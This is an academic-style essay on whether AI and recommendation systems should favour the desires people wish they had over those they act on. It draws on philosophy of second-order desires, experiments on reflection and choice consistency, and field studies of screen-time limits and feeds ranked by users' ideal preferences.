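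A patient who values thinness and wants her hunger gone fits Frankfurt's description of the unwilling addict, with food in place of the drug. She might take a pill that ended her hunger for good. A system that gave less weight to any desire a person wants to be rid of would give less weight to her hunger, and so would help her starve.

The theory leaves open which desire such patients would disown, and the answer may vary between patients. Maslen and colleagues note that an addict who no longer enjoys a drug rarely has any other reason to value taking it. Some patients with anorexia, by contrast, believe thinness is worth pursuing even if neither dieting nor losing weight gives them pleasure. But Park and colleagues compare anorexia to addiction, because dieting can become so habitual that patients feel compelled to continue when it no longer rewards them. A patient in that position might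 want to be rid of the drive to starve, while another with the same weight and diet could want to be rid of the desire to eat.

The difference matters for treatment. Stimulation might strengthen a patient's desire for food or give her more control over the compulsion to lose weight. More control would help a woman who wants to eat and can't bring herself to. A stronger desire for food would give a woman who values thinness a motive she rejects, although it might save her life.

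Asking patients afterwards may not settle who was right, because the stimulation could change the preferences they use to decide whether to keep it on. Many patients in the eating disorder research described earlier did come to accept that they had needed hospital treatment. But attributing a patient's refusal of food to her illness needs more support than her doctors' disagreement with her. The danger of death is a reason to treat her even without knowing which desire is really hers.

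### Observers and the true self

When observers judge which of someone's desires is really her own, they tend to choose the one they approve of. Psychologists and philosophers including George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe have studied this in experiments on the "true self". In the two heroin cases described earlier, observers tend to count Sandra's aversion as part of her true self but not her craving, although she rejects both. Knobe argues that such cases can't show whether her rejection of a desire matters to observers, because their opinion of heroin also affects their judgment. A fair test needs a desire that observers think is neither good nor bad.

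Knobe therefore adds a version in which Sandra is a student choosing between two degree subjects, A and B. She stays up at night reading about A, but whenever she thinks it over, she concludes that she should study B. She wants to stop wanting to study A. Observers have no reason to think either subject is better, so if they give weight to her considered view, their answers should reflect it here. Knobe reports that most people instead see the urge to study A as closer to her true self.

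He gives no figures for this case, and it may not be as neutral as he intends. Observers may admire a student who reads all night for love of a subject, and conclude that A would be better for her. If so, they are again choosing what they think is good. Either way, they are not giving a desire priority on the grounds that she endorses it on reflection.

Knobe suggests that philosophers came to link the true self with reflection because the two usually go together. The desires that people reject are mostly ones that others also think bad, such as a craving for heroin. This overlap would make the error hard to find in training data. If 95 of 100 rejected desires were for things like heroin and cigarettes, raters who judged only whether a desire was bad would get those 95 right. They could get the other five wrong, and those might include the young man's unwanted attraction to men.

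Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem. A panel recruited in 1965, when American psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a disorder, might have agreed almost unanimously to discount his attraction. Many panels today would instead discount his wish to lose it. Developers could test raters with reversed cases like Sandra's to see whether they discount the desire the person rejects or the one they dislike themselves. Developers could also ask raters separately whether they approve of the desire. These checks would show when raters were recording their own values, but not whose values the system should use.

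### Respecting the wish anyway

These cases don't discredit unwanted desires in general. Some of the patients on weight-loss drugs were tired of thinking about food all day, and a person can feel that way without being ashamed of food. *Identification and comprehensive characterization of moral disapproval and behavioral dysregulation-based pornography-use profiles* (Bőthe and colleagues, 2025) used the international survey to sort people into six groups. One of the two groups at increased risk of problematic use did not morally disapprove of pornography. Stigma can't fully explain that group's difficulties, though some of its members may not want to be rid of the desire.

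Dismissing a sincere wish because of its origin would also be paternalistic. The task force recognises that some people choose to live by religious values, and that some accept celibacy to do so. A system that told such a man his wish wasn't really his own would be treating his faith as foreign to him, as his church may have treated his attraction.

A wish's social origin also doesn't show how much weight it deserves. Health campaigns and disapproving colleagues may strongly influence a smoker's wish to quit. The task force observes that religious groups that accept gay people and groups that try to change them both work by offering members friendship and a new way to understand their lives. If learning a wish from a group disqualified it, a gay man's self-acceptance would often be disqualified too.

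Respecting a wish doesn't require fulfilling it by every available means. Some people argued that offering therapy to change sexual orientation increased clients' control over their own lives. The task force rejected this argument because the therapy had no proven benefit and could cause harm. It recommended helping clients cope with distress and explore what they wanted, then letting them decide how to live. This approach avoids endorsing either the attraction or the wish to lose it, but a system that ranks content or recommends services can't always avoid favouring one.

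### Signs that pressure has shaped a wish

A system could treat a penalty for keeping a desire, such as expulsion from a church, as one sign that the wish to lose it deserves less confidence. But penalties can also give people good reasons to change. A driver who would lose his licence for drinking may sincerely want to stop craving alcohol, and a woman who loves her congregation may care more about staying in it than about any romance. The absence of a threat doesn't show that the wish deserves confidence either, because people can go on feeling ashamed long after the threats have stopped.

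False beliefs are a better sign, because a system can correct them and ask again. Some people in the studies the task force reviewed had received false information about gay people's lives, and some had heard that family problems cause homosexuality, which no research supports. If someone stops wanting to change after learning this, the wish probably depended on the error. If they still want to change, they may have other reasons. A system can't check a belief about what God forbids in the same way. Someone with a false belief may also be right to want a desire gone, such as a smoker who overestimates the risk of cancer and wants to lose her craving.

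The wish may also fade when someone leaves the group that taught it. In Dehlin's survey, 53% of participants had rejected their religious identity, while only 6% had rejected their sexual identity. People who took less part in church life generally reported better mental health. But Dehlin surveyed people only once, and those who leave may already have differed from those who stay. They may also have joined a new group with its own expectations. A man who leaves Alcoholics Anonymous and starts drinking again may stop saying he wants to be free of the craving, but that wouldn't show that the wish came only from the group.

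## Whether reflection gives a stable answer

A wish to lose a desire can fade when someone leaves a group or learns that a belief was false. Premise 3 requires a wish that would survive reflection, which assumes that reflection leads to one answer. Suppose a smoker would reject her craving after one hour of careful thought but accept it after a different, equally careful hour. Her reflection would then give a system no reason to act on one answer instead of the other.

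### What counts as reflection

Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give after adequate information and thought. To find out whether the smoker would give it, we first have to settle at least four things:

1. Who reflects. It could be the smoker as she is, or an improved version of her with a better memory and more self-control.
2. What she knows. She might have only the facts about smoking, or also a vivid sense of life without the craving.
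3. How long she thinks. Ten minutes and a year could lead to different answers.
4. What state she starts from. She could be calm, craving, ashamed or in withdrawal.

The order in which she considers things may matter too. Suppose she starts either calm or craving, thinks first about either her health or the pleasure she would lose, and answers after either ten minutes or a month. That makes eight routes to an answer. If she rejects the craving on all eight, her answer is stable and we needn't decide which route is best. But suppose she rejects it on all four routes that start calm and on only one of the four that start with a craving. A researcher who always interviews her when she is calm will think her answer is stable, although she would reject the craving on only five of the eight routes.

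Her endorsement is stable, then, if every reasonable route leads to it. People will disagree about which routes are reasonable. Most would exclude thinking while drunk, but excluding a route because it leads to the wrong answer would be circular.

### Idealised preferences

Several philosophers have tried to define ideal reflection. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for someone is what he would want himself to want if he had full information and reasoned clearly. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible. Both accounts center on second-order desires, but only those people would have under ideal conditions.

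Nobody can arrange those conditions, and they don't specify the order of reflection. To compare two lives fully, the smoker would have to experience or imagine one of them first, and that could affect how she sees the other. David Sobel raised this difficulty for full-information theories in 1994.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the most ambitious proposal, a goal for a very powerful AI system that he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky expected some of them to be unpredictable or to contradict each other.

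One of Yudkowsky's conditions, that people should be more like the people they wish they were, gives second-order desires authority before any reflection begins. A devout young man might want to lose his attraction to men. If the system first makes its model of him more like the man he wishes he were, the modeled man will no longer have the attraction and will probably be glad. If the system first corrects false beliefs about gay people's lives, the modeled man may stop wishing to change, which would leave no unwanted desire to remove. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to guide how the system extrapolates, but the young man's wishes about that could also change during the extrapolation.

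### Whether the second-order desire should win

Even if we knew what someone would want on reflection, we would need a reason to give her second-order desire more weight than the desire it rejects. Watson objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is itself only a desire, so bringing one into a conflict just adds another desire to it. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires wins, much as Frankfurt's "wanton" doesn't care which of his first-order desires he acts on.

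There is also a regress. If second-order desires have authority because they are about first-order ones, third-order desires should have even more. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel described someone who wants a Porsche, wishes he didn't, and then decides he should get rid of that wish because it is spoiling his fun. He might then worry that only a shallow man would decide this, and so on.

Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment ends the series. In 1987 he compared this to checking arithmetic. Someone who has added a column of figures can always check the total again, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. On this account, a commitment's authority depends partly on a prediction about further reflection, which researchers can test. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks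 it.

Another view is that second-order preferences are just more preferences to weigh. They matter to a decision only if the decision would change or maintain a first-order desire. Suppose that, leaving her health aside, a smoker values a cigarette tonight at $5 and permanently losing her craving at $50. If skipping the cigarette would raise her chance of losing the craving by two percentage points, skipping it is worth 2% of $50, or $1, so she should smoke. She should also be willing to pay up to $50 for a pill that permanently ends the craving. If second-order preferences always took priority, she would have to skip the cigarette no matter how bad the withdrawal was.

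If the weighing view is right, the conclusion of the four-premise argument needs to change. A system should help her find the pill, but it shouldn't give tonight's cigarette less weight merely because she wishes she didn't want it.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, also counts first-order and second-order desires alike, and he rejects idealisation. He thinks that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if its object genuinely attracts them, which is more than being disposed to pursue it. He discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which someone makes you addicted to a drug. You wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose. You always have one available, and taking it gives you no pleasure. Satisfying this desire every day doesn't seem to make your life better. Heathwood can explain this by saying that the drug doesn't genuinely attract you, without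 appealing to second-order desires.

But Heathwood treats the wish to quit in much the same way. He describes a smoker who spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes for the sake of his health. All month the man does what he most wants, which is not to smoke, yet Heathwood thinks the month is bad for him and the benefit comes later. If he is right, knowing that a desire is second-order doesn't tell us how valuable it is to satisfy that desire.

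### Looking for an error-free self

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as which food is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They often try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error, and treat that as what they really prefer. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this method assumes each person has an inner, perfectly consistent chooser whose decisions are distorted by their psychology, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such a chooser exists.

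They ask us to imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. A second man, SuperReasoner, is exactly like Joe except that he has complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health.
2. These facts may not settle which is better for him overall, because there may be no correct formula for trading enjoyment against health.
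3. He has Joe's feelings, so he still feels inclined to take whichever is at the front.
4. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he makes no error by following that inclination.
5. A perfect reasoner's choice can therefore depend on where the cake is.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Their argument applies only when a person's reasons leave the choice open. This is more likely to be true of the woman watching videos at 1 a.m. than of a smoker with failing lungs, who may have overwhelming reasons to quit.

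In *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman questions their criticisms. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, quote him as describing a purified preference as an account of what matters most to a person, which she can affirm or dispute. On this reading, purification requires asking the person rather than finding a hidden agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification needs no inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks purification is futile because people's real attitudes are often fuzzy, while economists' models require precise ones.

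### The calm planner and the tempted chooser

Suppose a woman plans on Monday to eat fruit on Friday, but when Friday comes she wants cake. On Monday she may wish she didn't like cake so much, and on Friday she may wish she weren't someone who plans her snacks. She has a second-order preference on both days, so a rule that prioritises second-order preferences doesn't favour the plan.

Planning ahead doesn't guarantee better judgement. People often underestimate a desire they aren't feeling, and the Amsterdam office workers' plans depended on how hungry they were. Discussing that experiment, Infante and colleagues point out that even if hunger is a bad reason to plan differently, this doesn't show whether the apple or the chocolate bar is the right choice.

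If she still wishes on Friday, with the cake in front of her, that she didn't want it, her judgement when choosing matches her judgement when planning, and there is no need to decide which has authority. If her judgement has really shifted, it would help to know whether hearing her reasons from either day would change her mind on the other. The experiments on planning didn't test this.

### Reconsidering risky choices

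Researchers have studied reconsideration most closely with gambles, because precise principles define consistent choices between them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed six such principles to 110 people, mostly students. One was transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Participants could either have a lottery chosen for them according to a principle or choose one themselves, with real money at stake. They accepted the principles about 85% of the time, but accepted deliberately unappealing reversed versions only about 10% of the time.

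Nielsen and Rehbeck had participants choose between lotteries selected to tempt them into breaking principles that some of them had earlier accepted. Those who had accepted a principle broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The researchers then showed people each conflict between a principle they had accepted and their own choices, and let them change either, both or neither. People changed their choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases, gave up the principle and kept their choices in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%.

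Benjamin and colleagues found more convergence when people reconsidered repeatedly. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, showed them where their answers conflicted, and asked whether it made sense to answer differently. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the process. Among these students, inconsistent answers to differently framed versions of the same choice fell from 22.4% of possible cases at the start to 8.4% by the end. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

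To check whether the students were revising their answers just to please the researchers, Benjamin and colleagues also invited them to revise answers that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because someone asked. They may still have wanted to look consistent, but they broke one of the principles as often at the end as at the start. That principle was, roughly, that outcomes they might have faced but didn't should make no difference to their choice.

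People may correct fewer choices when they can see a good reason for breaking a principle. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. They left out the reversed principles, which may have made the others look more attractive, and let everyone revise all their choices. They also used lotteries in which someone might break a principle to avoid regret, such as this pair, where one random draw decides what both lotteries pay:

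| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but A offers a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%. One of the principles, which 83% of participants accepted at the start, implies that A is better. Yet one time in five, someone who picks A will get nothing and see that B would have paid €30. A person who hates that regret could knowingly choose B.

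Herweg and colleagues tested 237 participants on four principles, counting each participant's treatment of each principle as one case. In about a quarter of cases, the participant broke the principle in a way that was clearly either deliberate or mistaken. About 70% of these violations were deliberate, meaning the participant rejected the principle and still broke it after reconsidering. The other 30% were mistakes that participants corrected. This doesn't directly contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck, who offered revisions only to people who had accepted the principle they broke. Herweg and colleagues also changed several features at once, so it is hard to say which feature mattered most.

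Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-examined the original results and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They found that people want to follow all six principles, but they found evidence that people regard breaking a principle as a mistake in only two cases, including transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated principles, even when someone points it out.

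Even people who make their choices consistent can do so in more than one way. The statistician Leonard Savage was asked to choose between two pairs of gambles:

- In the first pair, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second pair, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000.

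These choices conflicted with his own theory of rational choice. To decide whether the theory or the choices were wrong, he imagined drawing one of 100 lottery tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets would pay the same whichever gamble he picked, so he ignored them. The other 11 tickets left him a choice between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure sum, so he reversed his choice in the second pair.

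Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with reversing a second choice to make it consistent with the first, but they see no reason to think that this leads to the only correct answer. Someone who felt surer of his second choice could have reversed the first and been just as consistent. Similarly, a smoker who hates her craving could end the conflict either by losing the craving or by ceasing to mind it.

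### Philosophers and the order of questions

If practice at reflection made people's answers more stable, philosophers' answers should depend less than other people's on how a question is asked. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, each of which kills one person. In one, you flip a switch to send the boxcar towards someone. In the other, you either push someone into its path or drop them there through a trapdoor, depending on the version.

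Among participants who saw the pushing version, 24% rated the two acts as morally equal when the switch came first, and 45% did when the push came first. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, across both versions, 26% rated the acts as equal when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky one when the options stated how many people would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options stated how many would survive.

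Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but there was no sign that order and wording affected them less. Thinking longer did change some answers, since 39% of these participants rated the two acts as equal, compared with 54% of the others. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgements.

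A minute or two is not much time to reflect. A smoker also has more experience of her craving than most people have of runaway boxcars, so she may start with a firmer opinion. But the order of the cases had no less effect on philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about them, so a system shouldn't rely on her saying that her mind is made up.

### Expecting not to change

People may also be poor judges of whether their present wishes will last. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than slightly younger people predicted. In one study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see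 their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see, today, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end of history illusion. Critics have questioned whether it is an illusion, because the main comparison is between different people and relies on their memories. Memory probably doesn't explain all of it, since an older survey that tested the same people's personalities about ten years apart found real changes. A second problem is that a person can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 6 out of 10 and thinks she is equally likely to be at 4 or 8 in ten years. Her best single guess is 6, which looks like a prediction of no change, even though she is sure she will change by two points.

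If the illusion is real, it weakens Frankfurt's comparison with arithmetic. People may stop reflecting because they are confident that they would never change their minds, and that confidence may be misplaced. However, the illusion concerns change over ten years of ordinary life, when tastes can change for reasons unrelated to reflection.

### Reflection guided by a language model

An AI system could ask people to reflect instead of trying to predict what they would conclude. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system in which a language model does this through conversation. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent gather apples near other agents' orchards and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. The procedure had four steps:

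1. The participant criticises several varied examples of the agent's behaviour.
2. The language model guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others to consider.
3. The participant says whether those features matter and why, and can revise their view.
4. The system asks about the example whose label it is least sure of.

A language model then used the whole conversation to predict how the participant would label new examples. It scored 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. In that study, however, a simple model trained on 30 labelled examples from each person reached 79%, so collecting more judgements gave more accurate predictions than a short guided reflection.

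These scores measure how well the system predicted labels that people gave shortly after the conversation, not whether people would stand by those labels a month later. The conversation may also have changed the labels. If it altered what someone meant by "respectful", a model with a record of the conversation had an advantage over one without it.

Interviews suggest that several participants reconsidered their definition after the system proposed features they hadn't thought of. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and a good suggestion can remind people of something they care about. But different suggestions might have produced a different definition. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different suggestions and comparing the resulting definitions. A newer language model would probably make better predictions, but it might also be more persuasive.

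Guided reflection also did not bring participants to agree with each other. Together they used 12 features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. Yudkowsky proposed a system that would act only where people's considered wishes agreed, and such a system would have had little to act on here.

### Reflecting on the desire itself

The experiments on gambles, boxcars and apple-picking didn't involve desires that participants wanted to lose, and few studies have asked people to reflect on such a desire. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who feel torn about changing a habit such as drinking, comes close. But the counsellor deliberately draws out the client's own reasons for change. A client who ends up wanting to be free of the craving might have reached another conclusion with someone who asked just as carefully what she gets from drinking.

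Reflection seems most likely to converge when someone accepts a simple standard and can see that she is breaking it, as with preferences that go in a circle. A smoker may be in this position if she gets no pleasure from cigarettes, can't afford them and sees nothing else in their favour. The result is more likely to depend on how a person reflects when several things matter to her and she has no settled way to weigh them. A man who drinks with his oldest friends and wishes his desire to drink were weaker could be in this position.

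In ordinary life, people sometimes reflect on a desire from the different starting points that an experiment would need. A smoker who has tried four times to quit has probably thought about her craving when she was calm, during an urge and after giving in. If she wanted to be rid of it each time, her wish has already survived several starting points. The devout young man's wish has also lasted for years and through many moods, but he may have believed the same false things about gay people's lives throughout.

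## Unwanted screen time and feeds built on ideal preferences

Phone use is the closest thing to a field test of the four-premise argument. Many people say they spend too long on their phones, screen-time records show what they do, and researchers can change what a feed recommends and then ask users whether they are better off.

### A bonus and a time limit

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020 through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed an app that logged screen time on their Android phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes of each participant's day.

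Participants first said whether they had used their phones too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks. Those who said "too much" then said how much they would ideally have cut their use. About 42% thought they had used their phones the right amount, and almost nobody said too little. About 40% would ideally have cut their use by more than a fifth. The question was about use, so it doesn't show how many people wanted to be free of the desire to use their phones. The surveys of smokers who want to quit have the same limitation.

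The researchers then tested two treatments, each on a random part of the sample. The first paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. The second let people set daily time limits on each app, and any change took effect the next day. The app closed when its time ran out. Depending on the version, users could extend the time at once, after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

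The bonus tests whether app use is habit-forming, meaning that using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the bonus, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Without habit, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

The limits are a commitment device that tests for self-control problems, meaning that people use an app for longer than they would have chosen in advance. Of the people offered the feature, 89% set a limit tight enough to affect them, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

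Allcott and colleagues think mistaken sign-ups, which were common in the gym study, are less of a problem in their own. Their participants kept the limits for weeks, and those who set tighter ones also tended to want larger cuts and to report more signs of addiction.

### How 22 minutes becomes 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on the six apps. This is about twice the effect of the limits, because their model also includes habit. In its simpler version, the calculation goes like this:

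1. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so a price of about $2.68 would cut it by a full hour.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, or 0.405 hours. A price of 0.405 × $2.68 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect. In the moment, then, people act as if an hour on these apps were worth $1.09 more than they would say in advance.
3. The lasting effect of the bonus implies that each extra minute a day, if someone keeps it up, adds another 0.49 minutes through habit. Those minutes strengthen the habit too, so the full effect of temptation is 24.3 / (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day.
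4. This is 31% of 153 minutes.

The third step is the least secure. If habit works this way, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. But most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a figure above 31%.

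People also differ widely from the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A system that cut everyone's feed by a third would take away time that many people are happy to spend.

Using the six apps less doesn't always mean using the phone less, even for people who want to cut back. People spent about half of the time saved by the limits on other apps. For example, the woman watching videos at 1 a.m. could reach her limit, open a game and still be awake at 2 a.m.

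### Whether people were glad of it

The bonus improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. The limits improved it by 0.04, which could easily be chance. The gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, and neither treatment clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. But both groups said afterwards that their phone use was closer to their ideal.

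The problem also looks modest in money terms. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 people would give up for the limits. They add that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it.

Allcott and colleagues list several reasons for caution in the 2026 brief. Participants set limits that matched their stated ideals with step-by-step guidance from the surveys, and offering the feature alone would probably have had less effect. Before the study, only about 5% of people used any app to limit their phone use. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so popular. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, and teenagers may be more prone to habit and less aware of it.

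Participants weren't asked whether they wanted to stop feeling drawn to their phones, but their response to the bonus provides a hint. They correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they understood that cutting back weakens the habit. They also knew about the bonus three weeks before it began, and could have cut back early to make the money easier to earn. But their early reduction was only about 12% of what the model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit. If people cut back so little when they had money to gain, probably few were cutting back just to want their phones less. But some may have hated the pull and failed to cut back for the same reason they usually fail.

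### Recommending what people ideally want to read

A time limit changes how long people look at a feed, but not what is in it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, changed the recommendations themselves. Their system comes close to putting the conclusion of the four-premise argument into practice, because it favours what people wish they wanted over what they are drawn to. They built and tested it in four steps:

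1. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each one, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read the article and how much they would ideally want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later.
2. The researchers trained models to predict the actual and ideal ratings of 10 of the articles from people's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42.
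3. A new group of 6,488 people answered those two questions about the 42 articles. Each person then received one recommendation from the remaining 10, which was the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or one picked at random.
4. People rated the recommendation and chose between reading it and getting a random article from the ten. Whatever they chose, they then had to read the recommended article and say what they thought of it.

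Both kinds of personal recommendation scored higher than the random ones on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Ratings used seven-point scales.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
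| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the other model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the ideal recommendations less but had a higher opinion of them. This was true whether they had chosen to read the article or would have skipped it.

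This supports premise 4. The models learned something about people's ideals from answers about other articles, even though the new participants were never asked about their ideals. But the models had more data than clicks, since people also said what they would save for later. Someone who wishes she read more about pensions may save articles on the subject for months without opening one.

### What the models may have learned instead

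Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed a lot, so the two kinds of recommendation would probably differ less in an ordinary feed. Each person also read only one article, and someone pleased to have read one piece on personal finance might tire of the subject after a week of such articles. The payments were hypothetical, and the difference in willingness to use the service again was less than a fifth of a point.

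A more basic worry is that the word "ideally" may prompt people to say what sounds respectable. The training data give some reason to suspect this. If everyone had been given the one article with the highest average ideal rating, that average would have been 65.1, compared with 68.3 for the articles the model picked for each person. For actual preferences, personal picks raised the average more, from 52.5 to 59.1. This suggests that people's ideals are more alike than their tastes, or at least that the model learned less about how their ideals differ. The similarity could come from ideals people really share or from a shared idea of what a sensible person reads.

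The ratings that people gave afterwards don't settle this, because they could also reflect a standard people think they should meet. Someone who thinks she ought to read about money may say that she would ideally like to, and later say that the article left her better off and was worth her time, because all three questions invite the same judgement. Participants weren't just being polite, since they readily admitted to enjoying these articles less.

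People give similar answers when they can set up a feed for themselves. *Alexandria* (2025) tested a browser extension that re-ranks social media posts by values, and users often asked for more knowledge (72%), usefulness (57%) and wisdom (55%). They may well want these things, but a better test would let people try both kinds of feed for a month and then choose privately which one to keep.

The study also provides little evidence about desires that people want to lose. Among people in the training data who would have got different recommendations, the ideal pick had an average ideal rating of 65 and an actual rating of 52, so they wished they wanted it more. The actual pick had an ideal rating of 50 and an actual rating of 57, so they wished they wanted it only slightly less. The system mostly recommended articles that people wished they wanted more, which doesn't mean they wanted to be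 rid of their desire for the others.

The actual picks also weren't very tempting, since people wanted to read them only about 4 points more than the ideal picks. A commercial platform with years of data on each user could find much more tempting content. That might make a feed built on ideals more valuable, but it would also make people more likely to abandon it for a competitor's.

### What users engage with and what they say they want

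Commercial feeds rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, users then said whether they wanted to see more like it.

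Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the latest tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones from those accounts, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm also favoured tweets that expressed anger and hostility to the other political side. So engagement is not always a bad guide to what people say they want, and in this study it was a bad guide mainly for political tweets.

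Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets, about 20 per user, by whether the user said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users may want this on reflection, or they may like to hear their opponents criticised. Asking them whether they want to see a tweet doesn't distinguish a considered view from another impulse. With only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, the re-ranked feed may also have lacked the civil disagreement that some users would have welcomed.

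Some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about their values, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from among these had a slight negative correlation with participants' values (−0.15).

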